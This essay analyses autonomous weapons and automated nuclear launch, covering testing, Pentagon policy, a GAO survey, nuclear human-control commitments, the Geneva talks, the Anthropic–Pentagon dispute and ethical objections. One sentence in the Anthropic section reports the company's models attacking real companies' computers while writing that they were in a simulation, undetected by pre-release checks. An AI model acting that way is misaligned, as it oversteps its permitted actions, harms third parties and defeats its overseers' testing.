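If the computer is good, the test leads to 12.5 more deaths, because the crew stay in charge for three more months. If it is bad, the test prevents 110 deaths. The test is therefore worth the delay if *q*, the chance that the computer is bad, is more than about 10%. Hegseth's argument holds for a system that is very likely to be good, but officials usually need some testing to know that a system is that likely to be good.

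Recording only delays would also bias the comparison, because officials could point to every drone that got through during a safety review but not to the accidents that reviews had prevented. The Senate committee's record of failures and near misses would supply some of the missing evidence.

The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar emphasis on speed. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its organisers set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission does not mention testing, though other offices may keep responsibility for that. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the organisers wrote in the memo that Hegseth can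 delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published on 14 October, gives a small glimpse of what happens inside such projects. GAO questioned ten officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. NPR reported these results:

| Answer or finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
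| Officials who said requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Filled posts in the division that helps teach those principles | 3 of 10 |

The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following them, and some projects were at an early stage. The first figure is hard to interpret because a team that has identified risks may have looked harder than one that hasn't.

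Ten projects is a very small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, three projects without a clear answer about monitoring is a poor result, since monitoring is how the Pentagon would notice that conditions had changed. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to clarify its oversight office's responsibilities and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

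### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have made more definite promises about nuclear weapons. Britain made one in its June 2022 policy on military AI. The United States, Britain and France made a joint one that summer in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States repeated it that October in its Nuclear Posture Review. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a shorter statement in Lima. Congress addressed the issue a month later in the defence act for 2025.

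| Commitment | Key words | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | No |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | No |
| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | No |
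| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | A statement of policy in law, not a ban |
| Senate committee's bill, June 2026 | No AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Only if enacted |

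The Lima statement covers less than the 2022 ones. A state could keep to it while a computer collected all the evidence, classified it as an attack, and left a leader four minutes to agree. The 2022 phrase "informing and executing" extends human involvement to the warning stage, where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began. But the phrase is vague, because satellites and computers have informed these decisions automatically for decades. None of the commitments guarantees the people involved enough time or a separate source of evidence, which officers who caught false alarms usually relied on.

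The Senate committee's ban would be stronger than anything Congress has passed on the subject. Four members of Congress from both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. The committee's ban would still allow AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

Other countries can't verify these promises, because inspectors can't check software the way they count missile silos, and a state could replace the software the day after an inspection. Russia, which said in 2011 that its Perimeter system was still in service, took part in neither the 2022 joint paper nor the Lima statement. The promises are still useful because they give officers and officials grounds to object if someone proposes automatic launch, and a state that is content to keep people in control has little reason to break them. They are weakest where a government fears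 that its leaders could die before they could respond, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

### Two more years in Geneva

Countries negotiate over other autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reported that the members instead gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an "international instrument". They will decide later whether it should be binding.

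The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

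Under the expert group's draft from the end of 2025, states would test weapons under realistic conditions, avoid those whose effects people cannot anticipate and control, and restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack. These restrictions could do a lot of good, as the comparison between the HARM missile and the Harpy suggests. But the draft doesn't specify a failure rate, number of trials or level of confidence, so two states could follow it with very different evidence. It also gives no outside body the power to inspect or reject a weapon.

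A binding protocol would not solve all of this. It would apply only to states that joined, and a software change can remove a drone's need for human approval from one day to the next. The strongest reason for having one is still that it would give states a common standard to cite when a weapon kills the wrong people.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest dispute over evidence in 2026 was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks. In January, Hegseth ordered AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Department of Defense,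 that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to help improve the systems' reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

This argument concerns evidence and is not a moral objection to autonomous weapons. It is also narrow, since older systems like the Phalanx use no such model. Amodei gave no failure rate and did not say what would count as reliable enough, so the Pentagon had no test to try to pass. But the claim gained support later that year, when Anthropic's own models attacked real companies' computers while writing that they were in a simulation. Checks before release had revealed nothing as severe.

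The Pentagon did not reply with evidence that the models were reliable. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei said was a label reserved for American adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

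Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon formally applied the supply-chain label in early March, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures that month, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued.

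Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to lawful use on classified networks. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order and published some of its wording. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That exception depends heavily on Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The president has since ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud and not on board weapons, which may restrict the Pentagon more than the clause about human control does.

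The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how to defend the country. A supplier's refusal is also a poor substitute for certification, because the buyer can go to a competitor that asks for less. But when the FAA refuses to certify an aircraft, no American airline can carry passengers in it. Both points are reasons to give the decision to an independent public body, which neither side had proposed to settle the dispute.

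The president's June memorandum turned much of the Pentagon's position into a rule for every supplier. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. They must also ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off their equipment during a war. It also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a model already in use has to persuade the Pentagon to act.

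## Would a reliable system be enough to justify the delegation?

Anthropic told the Pentagon that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which leaves open the possibility that a better system would be acceptable. Other people would object however reliable the system was. To see which objections depend on mistakes, suppose a weapon always attacked what its owners wanted it to attack and nothing else. Such a weapon is unlikely to exist, but even it would carry out attacks that its owners were wrong to want.

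### Better than frightened soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He was comparing robots with real soldiers, whose record is poor. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a noncombatant. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

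A robot would not be angry or want revenge. Arkin also expected it to combine information from more sensors than a person could, and to avoid the mistake of the *Vincennes* crew, who fitted new data to what they already believed. Perhaps its greatest advantage is that it doesn't have to protect itself. Imagine a car that fails to slow down at a checkpoint. If it carries a bomb, six soldiers will die, and if it doesn't, shooting will kill three civilians. Where *p* is the probability of a bomb, soldiers who valued all these lives equally would shoot when:

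- *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > 3 ÷ 6, so when *p* is more than one in three

If only a robot is standing at the checkpoint, a bomb will destroy a machine, so the robot can wait until it is almost certain before shooting. But a remotely operated robot has the same advantage. This part of the argument supports taking soldiers away from the checkpoint, but it has no bearing on whether a person or a computer should decide to shoot.

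Sparing people the decision may benefit them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that if such weapons reliably obeyed the laws of war, they would reduce both the psychological harm to soldiers and the moral burden that young adults carry for their country's wars. That benefit is real, but it matters much less than whether the right people live.

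In 2013, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin went further and suggested that if robots protected civilians better, armies might have a moral duty to use them. Human Rights Watch had said something similar about using precision-guided bombs in cities. But it takes the opposite view of autonomous weapons, and its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction by governments would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The two sides still have common ground. Arkin supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, and expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. Recognising civilians was still an unsolved problem.

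Perfect reliability would make Arkin's argument very strong for an army that wants to obey the law, but it would make things worse for an army that doesn't, because soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out a massacre and a perfectly reliable weapon would always carry out the order. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that it has to trust fewer people.

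### Defences that cannot wait

The argument from speed is simpler. When a missile is seconds away, a ship's crew can't usefully check the computer's decision, and if the gun is perfectly reliable, their approval would seem to add nothing.

This works because the enemy determines how much time there is to respond. An army hunting trucks, by contrast, usually chooses when to attack, and if a truck escapes while an officer is thinking, the army can often find another opportunity. Some delays do get people killed, for example when the truck is about to fire rockets at a town. Such cases justify automatic defence against the rockets more easily than automatic attacks on trucks, because a rocket in flight has nobody on board and is much harder to confuse with something harmless.

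### Retaliation without a decision

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), made the nuclear version of the argument in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave the president only six minutes to decide, compared with the half-hour a land-based missile takes to arrive. Lowther and McGiffin suggested that a computer could detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and order the launch. An enemy who knew this could not hope to win by striking before the president had time to decide.

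Lowther and McGiffin (2024) described the system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after an election, the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the computer would only remind the president of the closest of these choices. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy about the switch. Several different algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

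The best part of this proposal is rehearsal, which doesn't require automatic launch and would help whoever makes the final decision. As Lowther and McGiffin point out, a president would have less than ten minutes to make the decision and would never have practised it. Automatic mode is harder to defend. When the algorithms disagreed, a person would have the same few minutes to decide the most confusing cases. When they agreed, the computer would launch while the enemy's weapons were still in the air, which is launch on warning without the president's final judgement.

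Perimeter was meant instead to reassure Soviet leaders that it was safe to wait. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this is why it made sense to build it without telling the Americans. A system that lets leaders wait should act only after explosions and can be secret, but one that frightens an enemy has to be public. Supporters of automated retaliation therefore can't assume that one design will serve both purposes.

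There are also other ways to guarantee retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin considered building forces that could survive a first strike, but objected that many Americans would die before the country responded. Automatic retaliation wouldn't save them, because it doesn't stop warheads that are already on their way. If the fear is that the president will be killed, launch authority can pass to other people. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated it in some circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

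The same study tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. Its first experiment asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Of those told that Putin would make the final decision, 10.9% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 20% of those told that a computer would launch automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report that members of Parliament were also nine percentage points more willing to back down if the threat was automated, although on average they did not find the threat more believable.

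This is some evidence for the theory, but participants in the experiments read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that. In the game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Horowitz and colleagues compare secret software to tearing out the wheel and being unable to throw it out of the window. The scenario also gave the advantage to an invader. If automation makes threats more credible, it does so for blackmail as well as defence. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch.

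A perfectly reliable system would never launch on a false alarm, so would it then be worth having? Take some illustrative figures. The yearly chance of a nuclear attack is one in a thousand, the attack kills 50 million people and retaliation kills another 50 million. Officers would retaliate 90% of the time, and a computer always would. Suppose the computer's certainty deterred a tenth of the attacks:

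- expected deaths per year with officers = 0.001 × (50 million + 0.9 × 50 million) = 95,000
- expected deaths per year with the computer = 0.0009 × (50 million + 50 million) = 90,000

The computer would save 5,000 lives a year on average. If it deterred fewer than 5% of attacks, it would cause more deaths than it prevented, because it would retaliate in cases where officers would have held back. An enemy already facing a 90% chance of ruin may not be much more deterred by a 100% chance. If a false launch killed 100 million people, one every 20,000 years would be enough to cancel the gain.

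So the deterrence argument could succeed for a perfect machine, but it depends on an effect that nobody has measured in a real crisis. Experts who oppose automatic launch differ on whether a more reliable system would satisfy them. Hruby and Miller recommend banning fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven, so better engineering could answer their objection. Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, say a person should "always" be involved because accountable people must make the moral decision, and better engineering would not change that.

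### Somebody to hold responsible

The best-known philosophical objection is about blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something we would normally call a war crime. It seems unfair to blame the programmers, who built the machine to make its own choices, or the commander, who could not predict what it would do. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for its deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

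Wood (2024) replies that in almost all cases someone will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for what follows. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. According to the Blog of the APA, they also expect liability to fall sometimes on an operator and sometimes on a defence contractor, depending on the situation. Other philosophers have suggested that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does.

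Perfect reliability would remove most of Sparrow's problem. If the weapon killed only the people its owners wanted it to kill, we would know whom to blame for a crime. But a nearly perfect weapon might still kill a family by mistake once in a million uses, even after years of careful testing. Perhaps nobody was careless, so as the weapon improves, it becomes harder to find someone to blame for the mistakes that remain.

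We already accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. When a good vaccine very rarely kills someone, a government can compensate the family without finding anyone guilty, and few people would prefer a worse vaccine just because it was easier to say who was at fault. Armies could compensate victims too. Civilians have more reason to want fewer deaths than to want somebody to blame for each one. Sparrow's argument is much stronger against a weapon that fails often in ways nobody understands, because a commander could use it and then deny having intended the result.

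Human approval doesn't guarantee accountability either. Officers were supposed to review every target in Iran, but eight months after the attack on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry.

### Dignity and the right reasons

Peter Asaro and other critics argue that killing people by machine violates their dignity when no human has considered whether they should die. This could be true even if the target was lawful and the machine made no mistake. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) makes a related argument about the respect soldiers owe their enemies.

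A published reply, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are not really different in this respect from weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and killing someone with a cruise missile is no more respectful than killing them with a robot. Critics could answer that a person at least chose the artillery's target. But if that person spent 20 seconds on the choice, as Israeli officers described doing with names from the Lavender program, it is hard to believe that the choice respected the victim's dignity. A convincing version of the dignity argument would therefore have to require that a person give the target real consideration, and by that standard, much of what armies do now would also be wrong.

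According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also object that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. The article rejects both claims, along with Sparrow's argument about responsibility. The claim about rules concerns whether anyone could build a weapon that always chose correctly, so it no longer applies once we assume that someone has. The claim about reasons still applies, but if a mercenary spares a civilian only to avoid losing a day's pay, most people in the civilian's position would care more about being alive than about the mercenary's motive.

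Dignity and acting for the right reasons both have to be weighed against lives, so neither can settle the matter alone. Where a weapon picks out individual people and an officer has time to think about each one, requiring the officer's judgement sacrifices little, and dignity is a good reason to require it. If the same requirement caused many more bystanders to die, I doubt that respect for them would demand it.

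### Judgements that the law gives to people

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the laws of war place duties on people, who must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful. In 2021 it recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest. In its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it again urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

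One of these legal judgements is proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose destroying a bridge would probably kill five civilians. The attack might be lawful in the morning, when an enemy column is about to cross, but unlawful in the afternoon, after the column has surrendered. A weapon could identify the bridge perfectly both times, and the afternoon attack would still be unlawful. Avoiding this would require the system to estimate the bridge's military value to the whole campaign, and reasonable commanders disagree about such estimates.

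A commander can make many of these judgements in advance. The facts are unlikely to change enough to make the commander's judgement wrong if a ship's gun fires only at incoming missiles in open water for the next hour, but they probably will if a munition searches a province for a week. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar point about engineering, arguing that people should judge a weapon's reliability for a particular task and user, not in general. Better recognition therefore weakens the Red Cross's objection where a commander can foresee the circumstances, but not where the lawfulness of the attack depends on events after launch.

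### Easier wars and faster ones

Some objections become stronger as weapons improve. A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may be quicker to start a war. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total deaths would rise by half. But body armour and remotely controlled drones also protect soldiers, and few people oppose them for that reason. Autonomy adds to the problem mainly through scale, because a government that doesn't need an operator for each drone can send thousands.

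Even if automated weapons never malfunction, they could also make a war escalate faster. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation can help when one side uses it and do harm when both do. A fast computer may give one country's leaders more time to think, but if their rival also has one, both sides may be left with no time. A country that expects to lose within hours might use nuclear weapons before it loses control of them. A country might also rely more on nuclear threats if its rival's conventional weapons became much better.

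A weapon that does exactly what its owners ordered may also do so after they have changed their minds. At its reported top speed, Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the waters between Greenland and Iceland. If nobody could recall it, it might destroy the city on the second day even if Russia and the United States had agreed to stop fighting on the first.

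Horowitz and colleagues also describe ways automation could reduce the danger. Better sensors might reassure leaders that no attack was coming, and cheap commercial technology might help weaker countries defend themselves without nuclear weapons. They consider the overall effect uncertain.

The objections apply very differently to killing people, intercepting missiles and shutting down a reactor.

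| Objection | If the system were perfectly reliable | Killing people | Intercepting missiles | Shutting down a reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes mistakes | Disappears | Applies | Applies | Applies, but a needless shutdown is usually harmless |
| Nobody is responsible | Mostly disappears | Applies | Applies if it hits an aircraft | Hardly applies |
| It violates dignity | Stands | Applies | Does not apply to an uncrewed missile | Does not apply |
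| People must make legal judgements | Weakens | Applies | Commanders can mostly judge in advance | Does not apply |
| It makes war easier to start | May grow stronger | Applies | Applies if a good shield encourages an attack | Does not apply |
| It speeds up escalation | May grow stronger | Applies | Applies weakly | Does not apply |

Whether to delegate control of a reactor to a computer depends almost entirely on reliability, and for a ship's gun it depends mostly on reliability. There would still be serious objections to a weapon that seeks out and attacks people, even if it had a perfect test record. Such a record also would not settle whether to kill millions of people in nuclear retaliation after deterrence had already failed.

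### If a rival does it first

Supporters of automation often argue that it is too dangerous for a country to hold back while its rivals go ahead. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that Russia and China "are not constrained by the same moral dilemmas" as Americans. Even if this is true, a rival's decision can show only that automation is safer than falling behind, which could be the case even if automation is unsafe.

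Whether it is even safer than falling behind depends on whether copying the rival's system protects against it. In these illustrative figures, the rival's ships carry faster missiles guided by computers, or its nuclear forces launch automatically:

| | Chance that a missile hits a ship | Yearly chance of a mistaken nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side automates | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only the rival automates | 40% | 2 in 1,000 |
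| Both automate | 20% | 3 in 1,000 |

An automatic gun halves the danger from the rival's new missiles, so the navy should probably install one, although its sailors will still be in twice as much danger as before the competition began. Copying the rival's nuclear system makes things worse, because the copy doesn't prevent the rival's false launches and adds the risk of its own. It would be worthwhile only if it deterred enough deliberate attacks to make up for that added risk, and a country with submarines that can survive a first strike already has a strong deterrent.

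The argument also needs evidence that the rival has automated. In 2024 Lowther and McGiffin pointed to the growth of the Chinese, Russian and North Korean arsenals, but a country can build more missiles and still keep people in charge. In the best-documented account of Perimeter, officers take the final step, and China has agreed with the United States on the need for human control. Outsiders can't verify either arrangement. Schwartz and Horowitz add that if automated threats work, governments have a reason to pretend that they have automated. Another country that believed the bluff could then build a real automated system.

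A rival's behaviour doesn't change what an army owes to civilians, who did not choose the rival's weapons. The laws of war bind each side even when the other breaks them. Competition is a better reason to accept more risk to one's own forces, or to spend more on defence, than to put a third country's cities at risk from a false launch.

A country can also give its rivals less reason to hand the decision to a computer by not threatening their ability to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to be the most interested in risky automation. Chinese officials, for example, worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm.
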